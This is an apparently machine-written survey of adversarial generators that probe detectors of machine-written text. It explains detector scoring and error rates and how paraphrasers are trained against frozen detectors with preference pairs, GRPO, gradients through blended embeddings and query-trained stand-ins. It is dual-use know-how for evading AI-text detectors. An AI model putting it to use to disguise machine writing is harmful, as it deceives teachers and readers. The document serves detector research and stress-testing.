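# Adversarial generators that probe and stress-test detection systems

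## Detectors, their errors and the generators that test them

A detector is a program that scores how likely an item is to belong to a class its operator wants to catch, and flags the item when the score passes a threshold. The class may be machine-written essays, false news stories, synthetic images or malicious software. An adversarial generator is a second program that produces items of that class and searches for ones the detector fails to flag, which are called evasions. Researchers build these generators to find a detector's weak spots before a cheat or a propagandist does. Some projects keep the detector fixed while the generator searches, and others improve the two in turn. Both approaches differ from standard adversarial training, which makes a classifier more robust by training it on its own training examples with small worst-case changes.

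Gu, Li and Hu (2026), in *MASH*, found that the commercial detector Writer identified undisguised machine-written text with high precision in all six collections of writing they tried, including essays. They then used feedback from Writer to train a small language model to rewrite machine-written essays, and Writer classified 90% of the rewritten essays as human. Scribbr, another commercial detector, missed 95% of them, and Binoculars, a free detector that works on a different principle, missed 94%. News stories were harder to disguise, with 66% getting past Writer. An automatic measure of writing quality rated the rewritten essays somewhat above the originals, so the model had not evaded detection by scrambling the text.

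### Three kinds of detector

Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) describes a typical build that uses, for each language model, 300 of its essays and 100 human ones to train the classifier, then 100 of each to test it. Telling AI essays from human ones remains fairly easy when the test essays come from the same source as the training essays. However, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) note in *Fast-DetectGPT* that such classifiers do worse on unfamiliar subjects and on text from unfamiliar models. According to the research group Epoch AI, the makers of Pangram and Originality.ai, two of the best-known commercial detectors, describe their products as trained classifiers.

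A different family of detectors needs no labelled examples and relies on how predictable a text is to a language model. Such a model works through a text step by step and assigns a probability to every possible next word. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), the word "President" gives "Joe" a probability of 0.37, "Biden" 0.24 and "Donald" 0.11. The negative logarithm of that probability measures how surprising the actual word is: about 1.0 for "Joe" and 2.2 for "Donald". The average over all the words of a text is its log-perplexity:

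log PPL = −(1/L) × Σ log p(word | the words before it), where L is the number of words.

Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity, because language models favour likely words (strictly, tokens, which are words or pieces of words). Bao and colleagues' explanation is that a model imitates how people write collectively, while an individual writer starts from a meaning and an intention and doesn't particularly favour likely words.

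Their detector, Fast-DetectGPT, turns this into a comparison. For each position in the passage it draws other words that the model might have put there, then works out the average log-probability μ of these alternative versions and their spread σ. The score is

d = (log p(passage) − μ) / σ,

or how many standard deviations likelier the real wording is than a random draw. Machine-written passages typically score around 3 and human ones close to 0. Bao and colleagues found that the method caught about 80% of ChatGPT's text while wrongly flagging 1% of human text.

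An unusual prompt can make machine-written text look human to a detector that relies on perplexity alone, which *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) calls the capybara problem. If a chatbot is asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, its answer will combine words that rarely appear together. A detector given the answer without the prompt measures high perplexity and classifies the text as human. Binoculars corrects for this by dividing the text's log-perplexity under one language model by the cross-perplexity, which measures how improbable a second model's next-word predictions are under the first. An odd subject raises both numbers, so the ratio stays about the same. GPT-4's capybara passage had a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for human text, but its Binoculars score was 0.73, below the 0.901 threshold for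 flagging text as machine-written. On news, creative writing and student essays, Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's output while wrongly flagging one human text in 10,000.

Neither family of detectors checks whether a text is true. Both should pass a false story that a person typed and flag an accurate one from a chatbot. Detectors of false news therefore often check claims against evidence. They split a story into claims, retrieve documents that bear on each, and score how far the documents support or contradict it. In principle, changing only the style should not help a generator evade these detectors. The generator has to change the claims, how the story frames them, or which documents the detector retrieves.

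### Scores, thresholds and errors

Every detector outputs a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it flags an item. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of target items that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both. The operator wants a high TPR and a low FPR, but past some point can improve one only by worsening the other.

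A detector's operating point is the threshold at which it runs. Operators usually set it by deciding how many false accusations they can tolerate. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose comparing detectors by capping the FPR, adjusting each detector's threshold to stay within the cap, and measuring what each one still catches. They audited four detectors on 1,992 passages, ranging from news to restaurant reviews, and only Pangram could meet a cap of 0.5% and still catch machine text reliably. A cap of 1% is common in research but may be too loose for a school. Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, note that a 1% rate produced enough false positives to persuade Vanderbilt University to switch off its detector.

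A small change in the operating point can greatly change how much machine-written text a detector catches. In *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection*, Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues (2025) ran the MAGE detector, a classifier trained on text from 27 language models, on machine-written news. It caught 99.7% of the stories at an FPR of 5%, but only 5.4% at an FPR of 1%. Evidently a few in every hundred human articles scored as high as nearly all the machine-written ones, so a threshold strict enough to avoid flagging those articles also missed most of the machine-written stories.

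Researchers often prefer a measure that does not depend on the threshold, such as the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a random item that the detector should catch scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC can mislead because it averages over every threshold, including many that no school would use because they would flag a third of all human writers. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) reports an AUROC of 0.89 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.87 for Binoculars on text from the model GPT-4o. At an FPR of 1%, however, Fast-DetectGPT caught 35% of the texts and Binoculars caught 47%. Hans and colleagues found that the AUROC was often unrelated to the TPR when the FPR was below 1%.

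An FPR also depends on the harmless text used to measure it. Hans and colleagues cite earlier work in which commercial detectors flagged 48 to 76% of English-test essays by non-native speakers. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill (2026) set thresholds for a 1% FPR on clean human documents, then altered human text in the same ways that evaders alter machine text. In the worst case, the detector flagged every altered human document. Most evasion tests alter only the machine text, so they don't measure these false positives.

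### Why ordinary samples are not enough

Testing a detector on ordinary samples estimates how often it misses text that language models produce when nobody is trying to evade detection. The best detectors of 2026 do very well on such tests. When Epoch AI tested three of them on 297 passages that leading models had written from a plain request, Pangram missed none, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two. Pangram's result means that its miss rate on such text is probably below 1%. But an evader does not choose passages at random, and the test does not measure how hard it is to find a different kind of text that the detector nearly always misses.

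Evading detectors does not seem very hard. When Epoch AI had the same models imitate a particular author's style, the three detectors missed 10 to 18% of the passages, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones. Epoch AI used a single fixed method and did not search for weak spots. In Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector*, a journalist first looked for weak spots in Pangram, then built 588 samples around them. Pangram classified 86% of the samples as human writing.

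Results for humanizers, tools that rewrite machine-written text so that detectors take it for human writing, are more mixed. Jabarian and Imas tried one in 2025 and found that Pangram still performed well, while GPTZero and Originality.ai did not. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tried a different one on abstracts of scholarly articles. Before humanizing, Pangram missed under 3% of the abstracts that a language model had written from scratch. After the humanizer rewrote the machine-written and machine-edited abstracts, Pangram missed more than 96% of them. A different threshold would hardly have helped, since the average score of the recent abstracts fell to between 0.03 and 0.04, against a threshold of 0.5. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the humanized abstracts kept their scientific meaning, so some of those that evaded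 detection may be useless as abstracts. Together, the two results suggest that a detector's performance against one humanizer is a poor guide to its performance against another.

Rewriting as such is not what does the damage. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a small language model lightly paraphrased ChatGPT's answers without any detector to aim at, and the answers became no harder to detect, and often easier, for every detector in the test; the second model had apparently added traces of its own. Gu and colleagues' comparison points the same way. Against a classifier trained on essays, an older general-purpose paraphraser got 7% of the essays through, and their targeted rewriter 95%. (On academic texts the gap was smaller, because the older tool already got more than half of them through.)

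The choice of measure can hide such a failure. In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) trained a paraphraser on the scores of two detectors other than MAGE. Its paraphrases lowered MAGE's AUROC only from 0.98 to 0.89, but they cut its TPR at an FPR of 1% from 84% to 9%. Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written. Before the attack, the detector flags 84 machine essays and 9 human ones, so about 90% of its flags are right. Afterwards it flags 9 of each, so only half its flags are right. The AUROC stays high because the paraphrased texts still score above most human writing, but only 9% of them score above the threshold that 1% of human texts exceed.

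### How a generator searches

The simplest way to fool a classifier is to alter one item. An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed so that a classifier gets it wrong, though it looks much the same to a person. The change can be an imperceptible alteration to an image's pixels or a few substituted words in a text. Each new item requires a new search for a change that works.

Reinforcement learning trains the generator to evade the detector. The generator produces an output, the detector scores it, and training raises the probability of outputs that the detector scores as more human. The method needs only the detector's score, which suits text because a word can be replaced but not adjusted slightly. After training, the generator can produce evasive outputs without querying the detector again.

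A generator trained only to maximize a score soon produces outputs that score well but are useless. Researchers therefore subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's word probabilities have moved from those of the original model. When Nicks and colleagues trained a model against GPTZero with too weak a penalty, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.06, but one sample that began as a neuroimaging abstract switched within a sentence to British Army battalions in Singapore. With a stronger penalty, the AUROC was 0.16 and the text stayed on topic.

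A generator can be trained to evade detectors even without a detector's score. Pedrotti and colleagues used about 7,000 pairs of news stories, each with a human version and one by Llama 3.1, to train Llama 3.1 to favor the human versions. The F1 score of the detector Binoculars, a measure that combines missed texts and false alarms, fell from 0.99 to 0.33. A program that gave every text the same label would score 0.33 on a test set split evenly between human and machine text.

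### A short history

Setting a generator against a detector goes back to 2014, when Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images, a second tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. They used the detector to improve the images. In 2019 Rowan Zellers and colleagues applied the pairing to neural fake news, training a detector on articles from their generator, Grover. From 2023 researchers trained language models directly against detectors of machine-written text. Some wanted a more robust detector, as with RADAR (text, 2023), which trains a detector alongside a paraphraser. Nicks and colleagues wanted to see how easily existing detectors could be evaded, and described their procedure as very close to one round of generator improvement in Goodfellow's scheme. It cut the AUROC of a widely used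 classifier on essays from 0.83 to 0.26, which means that when the classifier scored a human essay and a machine-written one, it rated the human essay as more machine-like about three times out of four. Their generators had seven billion parameters, while the one Gu and colleagues used to get past Writer in 2026 had about 0.1 billion.

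## How a probing generator differs from standard adversarial training

Standard adversarial training, generative adversarial networks and probing generators all search for inputs that a classifier gets wrong. They differ in how constrained the search is and in what the developer keeps afterwards.

### Three objectives

The usual statement of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who worked with images. They choose the weights θ of a classifier to solve

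min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is a training example, such as a picture of a handwritten digit, and y is its correct label. An attacker may make any change δ in the set S, such as shifting each pixel's brightness by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss L measures how wrong the classifier is about the changed example, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is an attack, which searches for the allowed change that produces the highest loss. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts the weights until even that loss is small.

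The program starts from a random allowed change, moves the pixels step by step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls the image back whenever it leaves S. It then trains the classifier on the altered image with the original label. On handwritten digits, a simple one-step attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way still classified 89.3% of digits correctly under the strongest attack they tried. On small color photographs, a harder task, their best network classified only 45.8% correctly.

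A generative adversarial network also has a minimum and a maximum, but both sides are neural networks and both learn. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, wrote the objective as

min over G of max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

In this formula, x is a real item, z is random noise, and G(z) is the item that the generator G makes from the noise. D is the detector, called the discriminator, which estimates the probability that an item is real. The discriminator raises the total by giving real items high probabilities and generated ones low probabilities. The generator lowers it by making items that the discriminator gives high probabilities. Goodfellow and colleagues update the two in turn, and compare the discriminator to police and the generator to counterfeiters.

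For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)),

where p_data(x) is how common x is among real items and p_g(x) how common it is among generated ones. An image three times as common in the real data gets 0.75. If the generator comes to match the real data exactly, the formula gives one half for every item, and the discriminator might as well toss a coin. A perfectly successful run therefore ends with a useless detector, which doesn't matter to a developer who wanted the generator.

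In a probe the detector stays frozen and only the generator learns. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*, give a version for a model that rewrites machine-written text. In slightly simplified notation it is

max over π of E[1 − P(x′)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to E[s(x, x′)] ≥ τ.

The generator is π, and π₀ is a frozen copy of the model the generator started from. The generator rewrites a machine-written text x as x′, and P(x′) is the detector's estimated probability that x′ is machine-written. The KL term is the divergence penalty described earlier, and β sets its weight. The function s measures how similar x′ is to x in meaning, and τ is the lowest average similarity allowed.

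Dropping the constraint on meaning makes a generator look more successful. Wang and colleagues' model got 89.5% of texts past its target detector when trained only for evasion, but the rewrites differed too much in meaning from the originals to meet the constraint. With the constraint, it got 72.5% past. The constraint applies only to the average, so a few texts can still be badly distorted if most are faithful.

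### Six points of comparison

| | Standard adversarial training | Generative adversarial network | Probing generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | A classifier that withstands small changes | A generator with realistic output | Knowledge of what a detector misses |
| What training updates | The classifier | Both networks, in turn | The generator |
| How far an item may move | Up to a small, fixed distance from a training example | Anywhere, since there is no starting item | As far as the class, the meaning and the starting model allow |
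| What secures the label | The small bound | The item's origin: everything the generator makes is fake | A separate check, by people or software |
| How the search runs | Afresh for each example | The generator learns it, then needs one pass per item | Usually as in a generative adversarial network |
| What is left at the end | A hardened classifier | A generator | A collection of evasions, and a generator that can make more |

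Real projects mix these features. *RADAR* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a false-news system that updates both its generator and its detector, as a generative adversarial network does, and penalizes the generator for drifting from its base model, as a probe does. However, its developers built it for the detector. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) probed three frozen image detectors without training a generator. For each synthetic image, they searched for an imperceptible change, within a fixed distance of the original, that would make the image pass as real. The AUROC of all three detectors fell substantially.

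The small bound in standard adversarial training limits the attacker and also keeps the label correct. A picture of a 7 with slightly altered pixels is still a picture of a 7, so the program can reuse the original label without anyone checking the result. This works only while the bound stays small. As Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker allowed to change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform gray square, which no classifier could get right.

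A generator that rewrites whole items lacks this protection. Rewriting a false story might make it true, and a detector that then passes it has made no mistake. Machine-written text is still machine-written after a language model rewrites it, but it may no longer answer the essay question. Somebody therefore has to check the evasions before counting them.

In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) searched the noise inputs of a generative model of handwritten digits for entirely new images that a classifier would get wrong. They tested two classifiers this way. The stronger one came with a mathematical proof that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel could make it fail on at most 5.8% of digits. The search produced 1,000 misclassified images for each digit, and five people labelled every image. By majority vote, 88.8% showed the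 digit the model was meant to draw, though for the digit 1 the share was only 57%.

The two percentages measure different things. The 5.8% is an upper limit on the share of existing digits that an attacker could alter to cause a misclassification, while the 88.8% is the share of misclassified images that people could recognize. Still, a classifier with a proof of robustness misclassified thousands of recognizable digits. Song and colleagues do not regard the proof as broken, because it never covered new images.

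### Searching item by item or learning to evade

In *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, Baluja and Fischer (2017) replaced the separate search for each image with a trained network that alters an image so that the target classifier misclassifies it. Nicks and colleagues describe their training of text generators as amortizing the search, since the attacker does it only once.

Searching item by item remains common for text too. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025) describes using a detector's score to guide the rewriting of each text. The method needs no training, but the attacker has to consult a detector for every text.

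The two approaches also give a tester different information. A search on one essay shows that the detector misses some version of that essay, perhaps because of an accident of wording. If a trained generator gets hundreds of unfamiliar essays past the detector in a single pass, it must have learned a pattern that works across essays, which the detector's developers can look for. That pattern may work against only one detector. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that images from Baluja and Fischer's networks were rather poor at fooling other classifiers, and that training against several classifiers at once helped. Ranganath and Ramesh trained their paraphraser on two detectors and cut the average TPR of four detectors to 2.4% at an FPR of 1%.

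### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A school runs a detector at a false positive rate of 1%, and its developers have hardened it against attackers who replace up to five words in a text with synonyms. They test it on 1,000 machine-written texts of 300 words each.

The detector flags 950 of the unaltered texts and misses 50. A search program then tries up to five word swaps on each flagged text and finds versions of 30 that evade the detector, bringing the total to 80. Before the hardening, the total was 500. On this evidence, the hardening has worked well.

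Next, a generator trained against the frozen detector rewrites each of the 1,000 texts in full, and 700 of the rewrites evade the detector. Reviewers discard 100 that have lost the original's meaning, which leaves 600 evasions. The swap search had already found evasions for 65 of these texts, so 535 are new. It had also found evasions for 15 texts where rewriting failed, which brings the total for the two methods to 615.

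| Texts with an evasion found by | Number |
|---|---|
| Both methods | 65 |
| Word swaps only | 15 |
| Rewriting only | 535 |
| Neither | 385 |

The swap search missed the 535 rewrites because swapping five words cannot turn an essay into a different kind of text. Those rewrites lie outside the set S that the developers chose, so neither the training nor the test included them.

However, the generator's 600 evasions overstate how many different gaps it found. When the reviewers read them, they find that 570 exploit the same gap by recasting the essay as an interview. Suppose the detector also misses most machine-written letters. The generator missed that gap because interviews already earned it nearly the full reward, so it wrote no letters. Some of the 385 texts in the last row might evade the detector if they were rewritten as letters.

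Real detectors show a similar but smaller gap between swaps and rewrites. Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Attack*, trained a classifier on human news, machine-written news and altered copies of the machine-written stories. At an FPR of 1%, it caught 69.6% of machine-written texts with synonyms swapped in, 51.2% of paraphrased ones and 48.8% of those with mixed sentence-level changes. An ordinary version of the classifier caught 94.3% of unaltered texts.

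Teja and colleagues' training data already included paraphrases, so a detector trained only against word swaps would probably have done worse on paraphrases. But one kind of single-character change cut the TPR to 43.5%, lower than any rewriting did, so bigger changes aren't always more damaging. Teja and colleagues also made their altered texts in advance, without searching for the worst change to each text, so their method is a looser form of adversarial training than Mądry's.

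### How a generator gets stuck on one trick

Researchers call the narrowing in the example "mode collapse". A mode is a region of the generator's possible outputs, such as interviews or letters, and a collapsed generator stays within one or a few of them. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of this in 2014, calling it "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator maps many different noise inputs to the same output. They advised against training the generator for too long without updating the discriminator. Probing does this because the detector never changes. If the detector were updated, it would soon learn to catch interviews, and the generator would have to produce something else.

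*Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) describes a generator that wrote prompts meant to draw toxic or untrue text out of a language model, with a reward that included a bonus for variety. When the researchers removed the bonus, the generator produced only a very narrow set of prompts in both the toxicity and the untruthfulness tasks. One sample consists of little more than the words "would you" repeated.

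One might expect the KL penalty to prevent this, because it ties the generator to a starting model that writes all sorts of things. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show why it often doesn't. With reward R and penalty weight β, the generator that best satisfies the objective produces an output y with probability proportional to

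π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β).

For two outputs a and b, this gives

π(a)/π(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp((R(a) − R(b))/β).

In the example of the invented detector, suppose that interviews earn a reward of 0.95 and letters 0.85, and that the starting model writes both equally often. If β is 0.1, the trained generator should write about 2.7 interviews for every letter. If β is 0.01, it should write about 22,000 for every letter, so a tester who draws 1,000 rewrites has less than a 5% chance of seeing even one letter, although letters evade the detector nearly as well. A heavier penalty would make letters more common again, but it would also keep the generator closer to its original, more detectable style.

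Equal rewards wouldn't solve the problem either. If letters and interviews evaded the detector equally well but the starting model wrote interviews 50 times as often, the trained generator would also write them 50 times as often, whatever the value of β, so weaknesses that the starting model rarely exploits would stay rare in the results.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. If the starting model gives every output some probability, so does the ideal trained model, because the exponential is never zero. The argument is correct, and it rules out a generator that can produce only one thing. But a tester sees a finite sample, and an output with a probability of one in 22,000 will usually be missing from it. I put more weight on the description in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in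 Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where maximizing the average reward creates the pressure to collapse and the KL term merely pushes against it.

An attacker's output can also narrow only partially. In Tava's *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the variety of a trained attacker's output fell to about 62% of the untrained model's while its success rate kept rising, even though the defending model was learning too.

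Several remedies change the generator's reward. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward for good outputs that the starting model rarely produces, so that all good outputs become equally likely, and report more variety with no loss of quality. Song and colleagues tie each search to a different random starting point, because otherwise every search might arrive at the same image. A generator that rewrites given texts already has some protection of this sort, because each output has to match its own original. But it can still use the same trick on every text, so testers need to count the different kinds of evasion as well as the total number.

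### What a failed search proves

A successful probe produces a machine-written text that the detector passes, which anyone can check, but an unsuccessful probe is much harder to interpret. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), which describes how to generate test cases for chatbots automatically, states that if no test case brings out harmful behavior, the tester has evidence of low risk on the distribution of cases tested.

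A clean result bounds the detector's miss rate only for texts produced in the same way, as with Pangram's clean score on plainly requested text. A generator that had collapsed onto a trick the detector reliably catches would also produce a clean result.

A weak search can make a classifier look safe. When Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier against a one-step attack with a large bound, the classifier learned to classify the narrow set of examples that the attack produced. It showed no robustness against an attack with many steps.

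Training a generator against a detector doesn't guarantee the strongest attack on that detector. One of Nicks and colleagues' generators, trained against a classifier from OpenAI, lowered the classifier's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.63. Another, trained against a simple detector based on how highly a language model ranks each word, lowered the OpenAI classifier's AUROC to 0.58. Testing with only the first generator would have underestimated the classifier's weakness.

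### What a small bound makes possible

The case for standard adversarial training depends on having a defined set S of allowed changes, which makes it possible to prove that no change in S fools the classifier. Mądry and colleagues stress that if the loss is small for every allowed change, by definition no allowed change succeeds. Proving that a detector withstands every rewrite is hopeless by comparison, because nobody can say exactly what counts as a rewrite.

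Training alone doesn't supply the proof, because the formula requires the worst change in S and the program only finds a bad one. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting their attack from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The attacks all reached a similar loss, which suggests that much worse changes are rare or hard to find, but as they acknowledge, it doesn't rule them out. More searching did find more errors in the hardened digit classifier, which was 93.2% accurate against a single 40-step attack and 89.3% against 20 restarts of 100 steps.

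Even in the invented example, there are too many allowed changes to check each one. With ten synonyms for each word, there are about 2 quadrillion ways to swap five words in a 300-word text, so a guarantee has to come from an argument that covers all of them at once.

*CERT-ED* (2024) supplies one for text classifiers, covering words that an attacker adds, deletes or replaces, up to a set number of edits. It relies on randomized smoothing. The program makes many copies of the text, deletes words at random from each, classifies every copy and takes a majority vote. Suppose each copy keeps a word with a probability of 10%. If an attacker swaps five words, a copy has lost all five with a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%, and such a copy is the same as it would have been without the attack. The swaps can therefore affect at most 41% of the copies. If 95% of copies voted "machine-written" before the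 attack, at least 54% still do, and the flag stands whichever five words the attacker chose. (The program has to estimate the vote from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability.)

Deleting so many words can reduce accuracy. *AdaptDel* (2025) limits this loss by varying the deletion rate, since a long text can lose a larger share of its words and still be classifiable. It also compares smoothing with ordinary adversarial training under five published attacks. On spam e-mail and a collection of unreliable news, the smoothed classifiers were highly robust, while an adversarially trained one remained vulnerable to some word-substitution attacks. Neither work tested detectors of machine-written text.

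The guarantee covers only changes within the bound. In the example, a sixth swap could raise the share of affected copies to 47%, enough to overturn the vote. Similarly, Mądry and colleagues found that their hardened digit classifier's accuracy dropped sharply soon after the changes exceeded the 0.3 limit used in training. A generator that rewrites an essay might change 200 of its 300 words, and then practically every copy would contain at least one changed word.

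## Training a generator on the detector's score

A generator allowed to change 200 words of a 300-word essay can produce an enormous number of versions, but only some of them get past the detector. To find those, researchers commonly train the generator on the frozen detector's score.

### One round of the loop

Nicks and colleagues gave Llama-2, an open language model with seven billion parameters, the first few words of a web page and had it write two continuations. They scored both with a detector and marked the one with the more human score as preferred. After collecting thousands of such pairs, they fine-tuned the model to favor the preferred texts.

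For the fine-tuning they used direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that developers normally use to train chatbots on people's choices between two answers. Here the detector makes the choices. For each pair, training lowers

loss = −log σ( β log[π(a)/π₀(a)] − β log[π(b)/π₀(b)] ).

The preferred text is a and the rejected text is b. As before, π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the original, and β sets how strongly the method keeps π close to π₀. The function σ turns any number into a probability. Before training, both ratios are 1, so σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of a and halves that of b, σ gives 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. With a larger β, smaller changes in probability reduce the loss by the same amount, so the model ends up closer to the original.

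The ranking ignores how far apart the scores are, so a pair that the detector scores 0.51 and 0.49 counts as much as a pair scored 0.99 and 0.01. Nicks and colleagues also tried general-purpose reinforcement learning, which uses the scores directly and so keeps this information, but found that it worked much worse.

Later projects trained successfully on direct scores using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several rewrites of the same text. Suppose a detector gives four rewrites probabilities of being machine-written of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Subtracting each from 1 gives rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, with an average of 0.35. Subtracting the average leaves −0.25, −0.15, +0.05 and +0.35. Training then makes the model less likely to produce the first two rewrites and more likely to produce the last two. This includes the third, which the detector still scores as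 probably machine-written, because its reward is above the group's average. The updated model then writes a new group, and the comparison starts again from a higher average.

Preference pairs don't change as the model improves, so repeating the loop takes a deliberate second round. Nicks and colleagues tried this with Zephyr, a chat model of the same size, training it to write creative essays that the commercial detector Originality.ai would not flag. The first round took two hours, used texts from GPT-4, and cut the detector's TPR at an FPR of 1% from 89% to 32%. For the second round, the fine-tuned model wrote its own pairs, and the TPR fell to 23%. The AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.85 and then to 0.71. The second round therefore weakened the detector's overall ability to rank texts more than its performance at the strict threshold, where it was already catching few essays.

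### Why word choice blocks the gradient

An image generator can learn from a detector more directly. An image is a grid of numbers, so a program can calculate how the detector's score would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. From that slope, called the gradient, it can then calculate how the score would change with each of the generator's weights. Generative adversarial networks train their generators this way.

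With text, the calculation fails when the model chooses a word. A language model might give "large" a probability of 0.70 and "big" 0.30, but it has to output one or the other. If a small change in the weights moves the probabilities to 0.69 and 0.31, the chosen word will most likely stay the same, and so will the detector's score. A slope of zero doesn't indicate how to adjust the weights. Reinforcement learning and preference pairs avoid the problem because they need only the scores of finished texts, so they also work against a commercial detector whose owner sells scores but keeps the weights private.

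Meng, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *GradEscape*, found a way to use the gradient for text after all. A detector built on a language model begins by looking up each word in a table that turns it into a list of numbers, called an embedding. During training, their generator doesn't print a word. It gives the detector a blend of the embeddings of all possible words, weighted by their probabilities:

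blend = Σ p(word) × embedding(word).

In the example, the blend is 0.70 times the embedding of "large" plus 0.30 times the embedding of "big". Changing the probabilities to 0.69 and 0.31 now slightly changes the blend and therefore the detector's score, so the program can calculate the slope of the score with respect to the generator's weights. After training, the generator outputs ordinary words.

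The training objective has three parts. The first rewards the generator when the frozen detector classifies its text as human-written, the second rewards it for keeping the original wording, and the third for keeping the meaning. Adjusting the weights of these parts changes how heavily the generator rewrites the text. When the amount of rewriting was comparable, the generator evaded detection more often than four older tools in most tests. It had 139 million parameters, compared with 11 billion for one of the older tools.

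This approach has two requirements that a score-based loop doesn't have. First, the generator and the detector have to divide text into the same word pieces, or the probabilities won't line up with the table. Where no suitable rewriting model exists, Meng and colleagues build one from the detector's base model and first teach it to copy text unchanged. Second, the approach needs the detector's weights, which companies don't publish, so they send the commercial detector a batch of texts, train a stand-in on its verdicts, and use the stand-in's gradient.

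In experiments with detectors of their own, 2,000 queries were enough for evasion rates about 90% as high as with full access. They then tried two commercial detectors, each on two collections of text. Before the attack, the detectors missed less than 3% of the machine-written texts. Afterwards Sapling missed 45% and 58%, and Scribbr missed 79% and 66%. The average is 62%. Meng and colleagues could work out which family of language model Sapling's detector resembled, but not Scribbr's, and for Scribbr they simply guessed. The attack worked better on Scribbr anyway, so a stand-in evidently doesn't have to match its target closely. (Scribbr has since adopted stronger detectors.)

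But the generator has to train on at least some text of the right kind. Meng and colleagues gradually replaced its training texts with a different kind. Evasion rates stayed above half their original level as long as some of the original kind remained, then dropped sharply when none did.

### What training against one detector does to the others

In 2024 Nicks and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 for under a day and lowered the AUROC of OpenAI's classifier from 0.84 to 0.63. OpenAI had trained the classifier, a large model, to recognize text from the much older GPT-2. To check that Llama-2 could still model ordinary language, the researchers measured its perplexity on human-written web pages, which rose only from 8.7 to 9.0. When they allowed perplexity to rise further, the AUROC fell to 0.30. GPT-4 found the moderately trained model's text slightly more fluent than the original's, while human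 judges favored the original's by about as much, so the training seems to have had little effect on fluency.

Nicks and colleagues also tested whether a model trained against one detector would evade others. They used six public detectors of three kinds. Two are OpenAI classifiers, one large and one small. Two more measure how probable each word is, or how high it ranks in the language model's list of likely next words. The last two, DetectGPT and DetectLLM, reword a passage slightly and measure how much less probable it becomes, since the drop tends to be larger for machine-written text than for human text. For each detector, they trained three models with different penalties and kept the most evasive one whose perplexity had risen by no more than 1. Each row of the table is a model, and each column gives the AUROC of one detector on that model's text.

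| Model trained against | Large classifier | Small classifier | Word probability | Word rank | DetectGPT | DetectLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Large classifier | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Small classifier | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Word probability | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Word rank | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
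| DetectGPT | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| DetectLLM | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Training a generator to evade one detector also weakens detectors with similar mechanisms. Training against the large classifier lowers the small one from 0.78 to 0.55 and leaves DetectGPT unchanged at 0.81. Training against DetectGPT lowers DetectLLM from 0.82 to 0.54 but makes the large classifier slightly better at catching the generator's text.

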